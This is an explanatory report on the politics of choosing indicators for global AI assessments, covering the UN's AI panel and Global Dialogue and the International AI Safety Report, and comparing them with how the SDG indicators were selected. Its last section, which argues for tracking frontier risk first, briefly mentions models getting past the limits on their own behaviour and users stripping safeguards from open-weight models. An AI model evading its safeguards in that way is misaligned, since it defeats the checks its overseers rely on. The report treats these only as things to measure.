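# Political contestation over which indicators a global AI assessment tracks

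## Global AI assessments and who decides what they measure

A global AI assessment is a recurring report to many governments on what artificial intelligence can do, who uses it, what risks it carries and what effects it has. The United Nations published its first in July 2026, which included three measures of progress over roughly the same year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, reported that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. It also reported that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, though adoption is far lower in the global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) than in the North. In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and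 10% was everywhere else.

These figures don't contradict one another, but they raise different questions for a government. Task length serves as a measure of frontier risk, because a system that works alone for days is harder to supervise, and it raises the question of who tests such systems before release. Weekly use measures access, which raises the questions of who is left out and what it would cost to include them. The compute shares measure concentration, which raises the questions of whom a country depends on and what happens if that supplier cuts it off. A minister who saw only the task-length figure might ask for a testing laboratory, while one who saw only the figure on users would more likely ask for cables, training and money.

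An indicator is a defined measure, with a method and a data source, for following a condition over time. The method matters as much as the subject. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, rates each task by the time a human expert would need for it, then finds how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. In the UN Panel's chart of METR's data, that length doubles every 6.6 months on the earlier trend and every 4.6 months from October 2024. Governments can therefore agree to track task length and still disagree about how alarmed to be.

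A stocktake is a periodic collective review of where the world stands. Unlike an assessment, which needs only authors, a stocktake also needs governments to accept the same information as their starting point. Governments have not yet chosen that information for AI.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set a limit on warming, and at each five-yearly stocktake they can consider whether a given indicator is relevant to that limit. They have agreed on no equivalent number for AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, is the founding text of the UN's work on the subject. It refers to closing digital divides and to safe, secure and trustworthy systems, but sets no figure for either.

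Without an agreed end goal, choosing an indicator also means choosing which direction counts as progress. Downloads of open-weight models, which anyone can copy and adapt, are one example. If an assessment lists downloads as a measure of access, a rise is progress. The UN Panel noted that developers in the global South have used such models for crop forecasts and medical imaging, and that sensitive data can stay in the country. If the assessment lists downloads as a measure of frontier risk, the same rise is a warning, because users can remove the safeguards and the original developer can neither see the misuse nor stop it. Both readings are correct and there is no agreed goal by which to rank them, so whoever decides where to list downloads settles much of the argument over whether a rise is good.

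### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution makes an annual summary report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI the UN Panel's main product, and allows the Panel to issue shorter thematic briefs as it sees fit. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

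Governments have a limited role in choosing the members. The Secretary-General ran an open call, which drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. He then put a list of 40 names to the Assembly, which appointed them in February 2026. Their term ends on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

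The resolution fixes the outer edge of the Panel's scope, and the members fill in the rest. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that the Panel as a whole had picked the themes of its seven working groups, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Those themes are the seven domains of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July:

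- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in research, medicine, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, and effects on wider systems and the environment
- human rights, democracy and the supply of information
- culture, personal wellbeing and autonomy, and the safety of children
- how to manage and govern AI and make it reliable

None of frontier risk, access, or the concentration of compute has its own domain. Material on each is spread over several chapters, so it is unclear how much weight any of them will get in the first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) has announced for 2027.

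Nobody outside the Panel approves the text, and the United Nations says the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Bengio explained in June that each member of the Panel could read the finished draft and decline to sign, in which case the report would have recorded the disagreement at the end. Nobody declined, and a lone objector could not have blocked the others. Ressa told the delegates to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people who have to agree move towards the centre. The need for agreement presumably also affects the choice of measures, making the Panel more likely to drop one that a third of its members distrust than one that nobody objects to.

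By contrast, in the UN's older climate and biodiversity panels, the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules for preparing and approving reports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on an expansive set of operating principles for the AI panel and passed a vague resolution instead. The Panel's freedom is partly a result of that disagreement. Its independence from states and industry is still disputed, for example in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

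The supply of data is a less visible constraint. The Assembly asked the Panel to synthesise existing research, so it mostly reports what others have measured. However broad its mandate, it cannot track an indicator that no laboratory, company or statistical office pays to collect. The task lengths it reports come from METR, and the number of notable AI models each country produced in 2025 (59 in the United States, 35 in China, 13 in the rest of the world) comes from Stanford University's AI Index. The Panel found no standardised measurement of AI's environmental effects over the whole life cycle, and it found that evidence on AI's impacts comes disproportionately from rich, English-speaking settings.

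### Two fixed limits

The Panel may deal only with non-military AI, a limit that negotiators tightened over successive drafts in the summer of 2025. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June, "non-military domain" only described the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation in which governments promised to create the Panel. In the third revision, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth revision, of 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that version.

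The UN Panel applied the limit by excluding autonomous weapons and other military uses, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military domain. It kept misuse by non-state actors. A future indicator could therefore track how much AI helps a criminal or terrorist group make a pathogen, but not how much it helps a state's weapons programme. Many things have both civilian and military uses. A data centre may serve both a bank and an air force, for example, and the resolution has no rule for counting it.

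The Panel's reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the June briefing, Uruguay asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries, whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China, speaking for itself, also asked for practical and actionable recommendations. Bengio answered that the Panel makes none. He said that making them would quickly politicise the Panel, and that weighing the evidence against national preferences and values was the Dialogue's job.

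Under this rule, the Panel may publish measurements but not set targets. It may report that 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters is outside the United States and China, but not that the share should reach 20% by 2030. It is less clear whether the Panel could recommend a set of indicators without targets, since the resolution does not mention indicators. But nothing prevents it from publishing the same dozen figures every year. After a few reports, delegates would probably start treating those figures as the standard set of indicators, even though no government had agreed to it.

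### The Global Dialogue

In the same resolution, the Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. Governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss AI there, and the Panel presents its report. The Assembly named seven subjects for the meeting, including safe and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, and the co-chairs identify the main topics.

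For the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia grouped the seven subjects into four clusters. The United Nations published these as opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

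The co-chairs also write the summary, and the resolution contains no step at which governments adopt it. In the Geneva summary, which came out in September, the two ambassadors reported four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

- AI's promise for development, provided that governments weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access
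- the persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and above all the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation

The four areas do not include the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, although Secretary-General António Guterres had spoken in Geneva of common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, as a session co-chair recalled the next day in the UN Transcripts record. This omission does not show that governments rejected his idea, because the four areas reflect what two people heard over two days of discussion, and nobody voted on what to include or leave out.

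### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began outside the UN. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, according to the government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in 2026.

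As chair, Bengio has far more authority here than on the UN Panel. Under the procedures for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. The countries present at Bletchley nominate members of an advisory panel, and the UN nominates one more. These advisers comment on drafts. If they still disagree at the end, the chair decides, and they may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Like the UN Panel's report, this one makes no policy recommendations.

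The Safety Report has a narrower subject than the UN Panel. Its procedures call for a synthesis on the "capabilities and risks" of advanced AI, whereas the General Assembly asked for opportunities, risks and impacts. Measures of dangerous capability are central to the Safety Report, while a measure of how many Kenyan clinics can afford a diagnostic model would need some connection to risk to be included. The two assessments still overlap. Bengio is involved in both, and the UN Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of its findings on testing and safeguards. In June the United Kingdom asked the co-chairs how they would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. A frontier-risk measure can therefore reach the UN with its method already developed, which is a practical advantage over measures that nobody has built yet.

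### No mandate for a list

None of these bodies has a mandate to negotiate a list of AI indicators. The Panel synthesises research, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the Safety Report's chair is responsible for a scientific text. The closest provision in resolution 79/325 is paragraph 9, in which the UN General Assembly encourages UN agencies to conduct "mapping and analysis" and to report "on progress and challenges" in building AI capacity. An agency could develop capacity measures on that basis, but only within its existing mandate and budget, and no government would have to accept them as a common standard. This finding does not cover the UN Statistical Commission or the follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society, which have their own mandates.

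States and experts have no forum for negotiating the list of indicators, so they press their preferences wherever a decision on content comes up. Sometimes they argue from the mandate. At the June briefing, India urged "strict adherence" to the resolution and argued that, because the text names opportunities as well as risks, the Panel should not focus solely on harms. India did not propose an indicator, but if its argument is accepted, a list that contains only dangerous capabilities and incidents becomes hard to defend.

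Delegations can also use themes to argue for particular indicators. In an early outline for Geneva that the United Nations circulated for comment, the title of the first cluster covered "societal, cultural and economic dimensions". The later title added ethical, linguistic and technical dimensions, matching the wording of the resolution. The change may have been made only for consistency, but a delegation that wants to track how well AI models handle small languages now has a heading for that request.

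Appointments matter for the same reason. The Secretary-General's list of 40 names determines which disciplines are represented, and the President of the Assembly picks the two ambassadors who will choose the topics. After that, the authors decide what to cover, and governments can only make suggestions. In June, the European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity, labour markets and AI's effect on children, but the resolution leaves the decision to the Panel. The Panel's published plans overlap with that list on the environment and children, and add governance instruments, space, quantum technology and financial markets.

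In its submission to the Dialogue, the OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, offered its existing definition of an AI system and its common framework for reporting AI incidents. It asked the meeting to draw on "internationally agreed references" and avoid duplication. The offer is reasonable, because a shared definition of an incident would save everyone years of work. Accepting it would also mean that most UN members adopt a measure they had no part in designing.

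### The road to September 2027

Only paragraph 8 of the resolution requires governments to try to agree on something. It instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold intergovernmental consultations and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result goes to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the Assembly gave the task to the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea.

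A priority area does not specify an indicator. "Bridging AI divides" could mean the share of people online, the number of graphics chips in a country or the number of officials who can audit a model, and a country might do well on one of these and badly on the others. Priority areas could still plausibly lead to indicators. If the consultations produce five or six agreed areas, delegates at the review will want to know how to tell whether each is improving. They will be able to act on the answer, because paragraph 12 allows the Assembly to decide then whether and how the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Assembly could begin turning the agreed areas into indicators by asking the Panel to report on them every year or asking UN agencies to develop measures for them.

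Researchers have already drafted parts of such a list. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), written at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes that the Dialogue produce a roadmap with annexes. The first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which the UN Panel and regulators would help develop. It would set disclosure thresholds and shared risk categories, which are needed before anyone can start counting. No government is bound to adopt the proposal.

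There are good reasons to expect less. The resolution does not define a "common understanding", so a page of general phrases would satisfy it. The Geneva co-chairs conceded in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as Joris de Mooij (2026) quotes them in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*. Time is also short, since the Panel's first full report is meant to inform the New York session in early May, about four months before the review. Agreeing on headings by the review seems achievable, but settling the methods and data sources for each one would almost certainly have to wait until afterwards, and would need a body with the authority to do it.

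## How the Sustainable Development Goal indicators were chosen

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are the best-documented case of governments turning agreed headings into a worldwide list of indicators. All 193 UN member states adopted the goals in September 2015. For the indicators, they could turn to the UN Statistical Commission, where national chief statisticians agree on international standards. The Commission has the authority to settle methods and data sources, and AI has no equivalent body. The Commission gave the work to the Inter-agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), or SDG indicator group. The list still took until July 2017, and people who worked on it or studied it disagree about why some indicators measure much less than the goals promise.

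### From 17 goals to 230 indicators

Diplomats wrote both the goals, which are broad aims such as ending hunger, and the targets, which are narrower commitments under each goal. A working group of the General Assembly, in which 70 states shared 30 seats, spent a year reviewing the issues with invited experts and then negotiated the text in about three months, as von Haaren and Berger recount in *What Do the 2015 SDG Negotiations Teach Us for a Beyond-2030 Framework?* (2026). In July 2014 the group proposed 17 goals and 169 targets. All member states negotiated the final agreement in 2015, on the understanding that nobody would reopen the substance of the targets.

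In December 2014, the ambassadors running the final negotiations on the goals asked the Statistical Commission for a preliminary list of indicators by March. Experts at international agencies proposed 304 provisional indicators, and the statistical offices of 70 countries quickly assessed whether they were feasible. The IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review that 26 experts prepared for the Commission's March 2026 session, reports that governments worried such a hurried list would constrain the technical work that followed.

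The Commission created the SDG indicator group (IAEG-SDGs) on 6 March 2015, according to the group's official web page, *Inter-agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators*. Its members are national statistical offices, while UN agencies and other international organisations take part only as observers. Under the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), the eight aims for 2000 to 2015 that the SDGs replaced, UN agencies had led the equivalent group. The change gave countries more of a stake in the indicator list, but it also caused friction because nobody had worked out beforehand what "country-led" meant for agencies that had been producing the figures for years.

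The group first met in June 2015 and had to deliver a complete list by March 2016. It held three open consultations between August and December, which received over 12,000 comments from more than 400 organisations. The group initially aimed for one indicator per target but had to give that up because many targets cover several things. In March 2016 the Commission accepted the result as a "practical starting point". The Commission adopted a refined version in March 2017, and the General Assembly adopted it on 6 July.

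At adoption the list had 230 indicators, almost four times as many as the MDGs, which in their final form had 60 indicators for 21 targets. The Commission had asked for a list of limited size. According to a 2016 estimate, producing only the indicators with an established method in 144 low- and middle-income countries would cost $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year. Governments and agencies had expected new money for this work and mostly did not get it. In their 2026 review, the statisticians recommend that the next list have a small core for worldwide comparison, with separate lists for particular subjects and regions.

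### The tier system

Many of the 230 indicators were not ready for use. In 2016 the group began sorting them into three tiers:

- **Tier I:** an established international method exists, and countries regularly produce data. The threshold is at least half of the countries, and half of the population, in every region where the indicator is relevant.
- **Tier II:** an established method exists, but countries do not regularly produce the data.
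- **Tier III:** no established method exists yet.

The counts below come from the 2026 review and the IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024). "Mixed" indicators have components in different tiers.

| | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 | 230 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
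| November 2024 | 161 | 62 | 0 | 8 | 231 |
| November 2025 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

A tier III indicator describes something to be measured but has no established method for measuring it. If it is the only indicator for its target, no country can show whether it is keeping the commitment that governments made. More than a third of the indicators started in tier III. A tier II indicator has a method but may be no more useful in practice, since without data it produces no figures either.

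Target 11.3 shows how part of a commitment can go unmeasured. In it, governments promised, among other things, that residents would take part in planning their cities. Indicator 11.3.2 covers that promise, but in November 2024, seven years after adoption, the global database still had no data for it. The only figures available for the target in those years were for its other indicator, which concerns how fast cities take up land.

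By 2020 agencies, governments and expert groups had cleared tier III, which is an achievement given that new statistical standards usually take many years. According to the United Nations (2026), the global database had figures for roughly half the indicators in 2016 and for nearly all of them by March 2026. But an indicator counts as having data even if it has only a single figure from one year. For Goals 5, 11, 13 and 16 (gender, cities, climate, and peace and justice), fewer than 30% of the possible series have even two data points since 2015, the minimum for seeing a change.

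The group later turned the tiers into an entry test for proposals. For its last full revision of the list, in 2024, it refused to consider any proposal without an agreed method and data from at least 40% of countries. It received 68 proposals and recommended 11 changes, including three new indicators. None of the 83 original tier III indicators would have passed this test when the General Assembly adopted them. Indicators listed early without a method had years to acquire one, but a later proposal needed a method and data before the group would consider it, even if it was a better idea.

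### What a custodian agency controls

Each indicator has one or more custodian agencies, international organisations that develop its method and compile its data. They also check estimates with governments, calculate the regional and world totals, and write the text that accompanies the figures. Decisions about method affect the results. An indicator of how many people use the internet, for example, requires a decision about whether going online once in three months is enough to count. A stricter definition would widen the measured gap between rich and poor countries even if internet use stayed the same in both.

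The custodian also applies to have its indicator moved to a higher tier, so it influences when a subject is treated as measurable. Because agencies drafted the first 304 proposals, the same organisation could suggest an indicator, define it, calculate it and describe the results.

Countries pushed back through the SDG indicator group, which insisted that agencies disclose which figures came from models rather than national data, and that governments be able to check estimates about themselves. Early on, some of these disagreements ended with nothing being published. When the group's members objected to a method, some custodian agencies bypassed the group by asking national ministries to support the indicator, according to the IAEG-SDGs review. The statisticians report that relations improved as procedures became clearer.

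The World Bank's role in Goal 10, on inequality, shows how much influence a custodian can have. The bank proposed the measure behind the goal's leading target and is the custodian of the resulting indicator. Its Development Data Group is also credited with the official account of progress in the UN Statistics Division (2025) report on the goal. According to that account, 7 in 10 upper-middle- and high-income countries had made progress, compared with fewer than half of poorer countries. These figures are evidence of falling inequality only to the extent that the bank's measure captures it.

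### The dispute over inequality in Goal 10

Governments first disagreed over whether inequality should be a separate goal. The co-chairs of the working group left it out of their April 2014 draft, restored it on 2 June and merged it into the poverty goal on 16 June, as Sengupta (2014) reported in *SDGs* for the Third World Network, an organisation that follows UN negotiations from a developing-country viewpoint. In the final text it was a separate goal again, Goal 10. The Group of 77 and China had pushed for this throughout. Several developed countries proposed moving all its targets to other goals, which would have left it empty without any country having to oppose it openly.

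The Group of 77 and China wanted the list to include inequality between rich and poor countries, and argued that targets on inequality within countries would burden developing countries more. A different, looser coalition wanted to measure how much the richest people in each society have. Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad (2018), in *‘Leaving no one behind’ as a site of contestation and reinterpretation*, name the UN human rights office in particular as a member, along with civil society groups and academics. Ninety economists and development thinkers signed a letter in support.

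This coalition preferred the Palma ratio, the income share of the richest 10% divided by that of the poorest 40%. In many countries the half of the population in between receives about half of all income, so countries differ mostly in how the richest 10% and poorest 40% split the rest. The better-known Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person receives all income), responds more to changes in the middle.

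The World Bank wanted to track income growth among the poorest 40%, which it called its measure of "shared prosperity", and most developed countries backed this measure. It fit the view of a high-level panel, whose co-chairs included the British prime minister David Cameron, that the new goals should finish the work on poverty and "leave no one behind". Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad suggest another motive, which is that a goal on extreme inequality would have raised awkward questions in the donor countries themselves. Their account relies partly on interviews with officials who took part. The positions they describe are well supported, but the motive is their interpretation.

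Goal 10 uses the growth measure. Target 10.1 calls for the incomes of the poorest 40% to grow faster than the national average by 2030, and indicator 10.1.1 compares the two growth rates. Neither the target nor the indicator mentions the richest, and any margin above the average counts as success. The Group of 77 and China had little more success with its own priority, narrowing income gaps between countries, for which Goal 10 has no target.

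An invented example shows how a country can meet the target and become more unequal at the top. Its total income rises from 100 to 110, divided as follows:

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 40% | 20 | 22.4 | 12% |
| Middle 50% | 50 | 51.6 | 3.2% |
| Richest 10% | 30 | 36 | 20% |
| Whole country | 100 | 110 | 10% |

The incomes of the poorest 40% grew by 12% while the average grew by 10%, so the country met target 10.1. However, its Palma ratio rose from 1.50 (30 divided by 20) to 1.61 (36 divided by 22.4). The poorest 40% and the richest 10% both increased their share of total income, while the share of the middle fell from 50% to 47%. Conversely, if the poorest gain slightly less than average and the richest gain even less, the country misses the target while its Palma ratio improves.

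Even people who favour the Palma ratio disagree about how often the example occurs in real life. Just before the 2015 summit, supporters of the ratio described such cases as "relatively uncommon" in Global Policy's *Top Incomes Drive Inequality*. Development Finance International, a group that campaigns for better inequality indicators, says that many countries have "shared prosperity" while income becomes more concentrated at the top. According to figures that SDG Action took from the UN's 2026 progress report, the poorest 40% did better than the national average in 58% of 112 countries between 2015 and 2025. These official figures cannot settle the disagreement because they don't show what happened to the richest tenth in those countries.

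When the SDG indicator group consulted on its list in 2015, several governments, the UN human rights office and many civil society groups asked for an alternative to the growth measure, usually the Palma ratio. Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad found that "no real debate" followed, because the growth measure matched the wording of the target exactly. The World Bank had conceded in a background paper that growth among the poorest 40% is not a measure of inequality, though it argued that comparing it with average growth gives "an impression" of inequality. Writers on the World Bank's blog later pointed out that the measure also gives most weight to the better-off people within the poorest 40%.

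Diplomats made the decisive choice before the statisticians started, by writing the World Bank's measure into target 10.1. After that, a technically correct indicator could only repeat the measure. Fukuda-Parr (2019), in *Keeping Out Extreme Inequality from the SDG Agenda*, concludes that inserting it at the target stage was "strategic".

Supporters of the Palma ratio tried again in 2024. In the *2025 Comprehensive Review Proposal Submission Form*, Oxfam and its partners asked the group to add the ratio alongside the existing indicator. They pointed out that this would need no new surveys, since the World Bank could calculate the ratio from data it already uses, and that figures since 2010 cover 139 countries with about 90% of the world's population. They proposed keeping the bank as custodian. The ratio was one of 15 proposals shortlisted for public consultation, according to Development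 Finance International's *Saving SDG 10 campaign to enhance monitoring moves ahead*, but the group did not include it in the 11 changes it recommended, and its report did not explain why.

Adding the ratio would not necessarily have made governments look bad. Oxfam's table of 163 countries shows the average share of the richest tenth falling from 31.4% in 1990 to 29.0% in the latest year, while that of the poorest 40% rose from 17.1% to 18.3%. Omitting the ratio mainly loses information about countries that differ from the average. In at least one of them, the top share rose by more than eight percentage points. Other measures have since supplied some of the missing information. By 2024 Goal 10 had an indicator on how far taxes and public spending change the Gini coefficient, and the World Bank had agreed to track in its corporate scorecard the number of countries with a high Gini.

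### Why ambition slipped

Goal 10 was one of eight goals examined in a research project on how the SDGs came about. The project also included two studies of data problems, according to *Knowledge and Politics in Setting and Measuring SDGs* (2019) by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation that helped present the project. In *Knowledge and Politics in Setting and Measuring the SDGs*, Fukuda-Parr and McNeill (2019) report a "slippage in ambition" across many goals when negotiators and statisticians selected the targets and indicators. They write that this happened sometimes because a suitable indicator was hard to define, and sometimes because people who disliked a goal used the indicator to change its meaning. Case studies can show that both happened, but not how often.

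Adams, Bissio and Judd (2016) argued in *Measuring Accountability* that the first indicator list, from March 2016, narrowed the agenda that governments had agreed six months earlier.

The statisticians put more of the blame on the text they received. Their 2026 review cites an estimate that only about 30% of the 169 targets, or some 50, contain a number against which to judge success. They add that diplomats consulted them late or at short notice, though not all of their input came late. Statisticians sent the working group 29 technical notes while it was still meeting, and in June 2014 they matched possible indicators to its draft targets and checked whether data existed. They could give advice, but they had no formal role in the decision and could not make anyone act on what they said. Many of the statisticians who wrote the review also helped to build the list, which may incline them to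 look for faults in the stage before theirs.

Practical difficulty could account for much of the record. One indicator cannot properly measure a target with four aims, and governments with something to hide cannot be responsible for all 83 indicators that lacked a method. *A very major achievement*, from the University of Oslo, gives the sustainable agriculture indicator, which combines nine sub-indicators, as an example of genuine difficulty. Practical problems can also make an indicator less ambitious years after it was chosen. One education indicator used to cover whether people reach a set level in both reading and arithmetic. In 2024 the group proposed replacing it with the ordinary literacy rate, which is far easier to collect but leaves out arithmetic.

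It does not fit target 10.1, which is clear enough to produce a yes or no for every country with data. The surveys behind the target would have served equally well for the Palma ratio. Earlier advice from statisticians would probably have made the target more precise by adding a required margin of growth, but it would still have addressed the wrong thing, at least for anyone who took the title of Goal 10 literally.

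In target 10.2, governments promised the social, economic and political inclusion of everyone, whatever their sex, age, disability, race, ethnicity, origin or religion. The indicator counts people living on less than half the median income, broken down by sex, age and disability. It leaves out political inclusion and ethnicity. Fukuda-Parr and Hegstad treat this as a narrowing of the agenda, and it is one. But statisticians still have no international standard for identifying some groups, including national minorities, and legal limits or the sensitivity of a subject can keep a country from collecting the data. A government that would prefer not to publish figures on its minorities can truthfully cite these problems, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether the figures are missing because of reluctance or genuine difficulty.

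The targets were vague partly for political reasons. Negotiators had left an "X" in some targets where a number should go, and when they could not agree on the numbers in 2015, they settled on phrases such as "substantially increase", as von Haaren and Berger describe. The statisticians are right that the loose wording made their work harder, but some governments would not have agreed to a number. If diplomats are asked for more measurable targets next time, they will have to have that argument earlier, and they may end up with fewer targets or none.

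Politics also continued in the technical work. In their review, the statisticians acknowledge that governments had instructed some members of the SDG indicator group to oppose sensitive indicators. Kapto (2019), in *Layers of Politics and Power Struggles in the SDG Indicators Process*, considers such a spillover inevitable after such large negotiations, and von Haaren and Berger judge that the indicator stage was more politicised than the working group that wrote the goals. The pressure did not always make the indicators less ambitious, since civil society groups helped secure one on deaths in conflict (16.1.2) that many would have thought too difficult.

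Difficulty of measurement probably explains more of the weak indicators than political choice does, because so many of them began without a method. But political choice explains some of the most important weak indicators, and in the best-documented case that choice was made in the wording of a target, before statisticians had any say.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The SDG statisticians started with 169 agreed targets, however vague. Governments have agreed on no such targets for AI, which makes a bad indicator harder to challenge. Critics of indicator 10.1.1 could show what it missed by comparing it with the title of Goal 10, which every government had accepted. Someone who thinks an AI assessment measures the wrong thing can cite only general phrases about safe systems and digital divides, which most indicators would fit.

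The other large difference is in the available data. National statistical offices had been running household surveys and censuses for decades, so 83 SDG indicators had both a method and regular figures from the start. These offices can ask people whether they use AI, but they have no comparable record of what the leading models can do or where the chips are. An SDG custodian agency must also check its estimates with the country concerned. When a figure describes a company's model, nobody has a similar duty to check it or a similar right to object.

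Even the SDG indicator group's tiers would need rewriting for an AI assessment, because they take into account how many countries produce data for an indicator. That criterion makes sense for school attendance or child deaths. But the length of task that an AI system can complete on its own is not a national statistic, and a single laboratory could measure it for the whole world.

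## The case for tracking frontier risk first

Frontier-risk measures track dangerous capabilities, safeguards or incidents involving the most capable AI models. Several already exist, which is a practical reason to begin with them, but advocates of this approach mainly cite the kind of harm involved.

### Late evidence and lasting harm

Frontier risks cross borders easily. A company can release a model in one country and people can use it the same day almost anywhere, so a government can't protect its citizens just by regulating its own developers. Some of the harm may also be permanent. Nobody can recall a model's published weights (the numbers that make it work) or a pathogen that a novice has built with a model's help. The evidence also comes late, since researchers need time to study the effects of a system that its developer may soon replace.

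*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst where scientific evidence is most limited, so the report concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same dilemma and adds that mistakes with AI are "not always reversible".

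The dilemma warns against acting too early as well as too late, so it does not by itself justify restrictions. It is a better argument for measurement, which costs little compared with regulation and shortens the wait for evidence. Someone who holds this view can grant that unequal access does more harm today and still want the first indicators to cover catastrophic risk, because they believe governments can correct the harm from unequal access even if they find it late, but perhaps not the harm from a pathogen. People who lost ten years of schooling or income in the meantime might dispute that the harm from unequal access can be corrected late.

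The UN Panel's co-chairs come close to this position. In statements the UN published in July, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. Neither said that an assessment should track those risks before anything else. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the written consultation before the Geneva meeting, most groups other than governments ranked safety first, while governments put capacity building first.

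Some governments have supported parts of the argument. Those that met at Bletchley in 2023 declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asks for an up-to-date, shared understanding of AI capabilities. In Geneva, the European Union's representative asked for independent science that governments can rely on, and warned them against competing to lower their standards. India was the most specific. Its minister Ashwini Vaishnaw complains in another foreword of "limited quantitative benchmarks" for managing risk. Britain, the EU and India all want better information about frontier AI. We can only infer that any of them would rank risk measures above other indicators, and the inference is doubtful for India, which had urged the UN Panel not to focus solely on harms.

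The Safety Report gives the UN a reason not to put frontier risk first. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN Panel, so the Panel could leave the subject to them. But they list only 29 countries as having nominated advisers, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria but not the United States.

### Four candidate measures

| Measure | What it counts | Who produces the data |
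|---|---|---|
| Task length | The human working time of tasks that AI agents complete in half of their attempts | METR, an independent research group |
| Tests of dangerous capability | Whether a model can help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Mostly developers, with some government institutes and outside evaluators |
| Strength of safeguards | How often an attacker, or the model itself, gets past the limits on its behaviour | Mostly developers and security researchers |
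| Incident reports | Harmful events that somebody noticed and recorded | Databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and some regulators |

Task length, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has the clearest definition. The UN Panel's July figure, a doubling every four to seven months, is already out of date. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If that pace holds, task length will grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the slow end of the July range, and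 the figure in an annual report will be about a tenth of the true one by the time the next edition appears.

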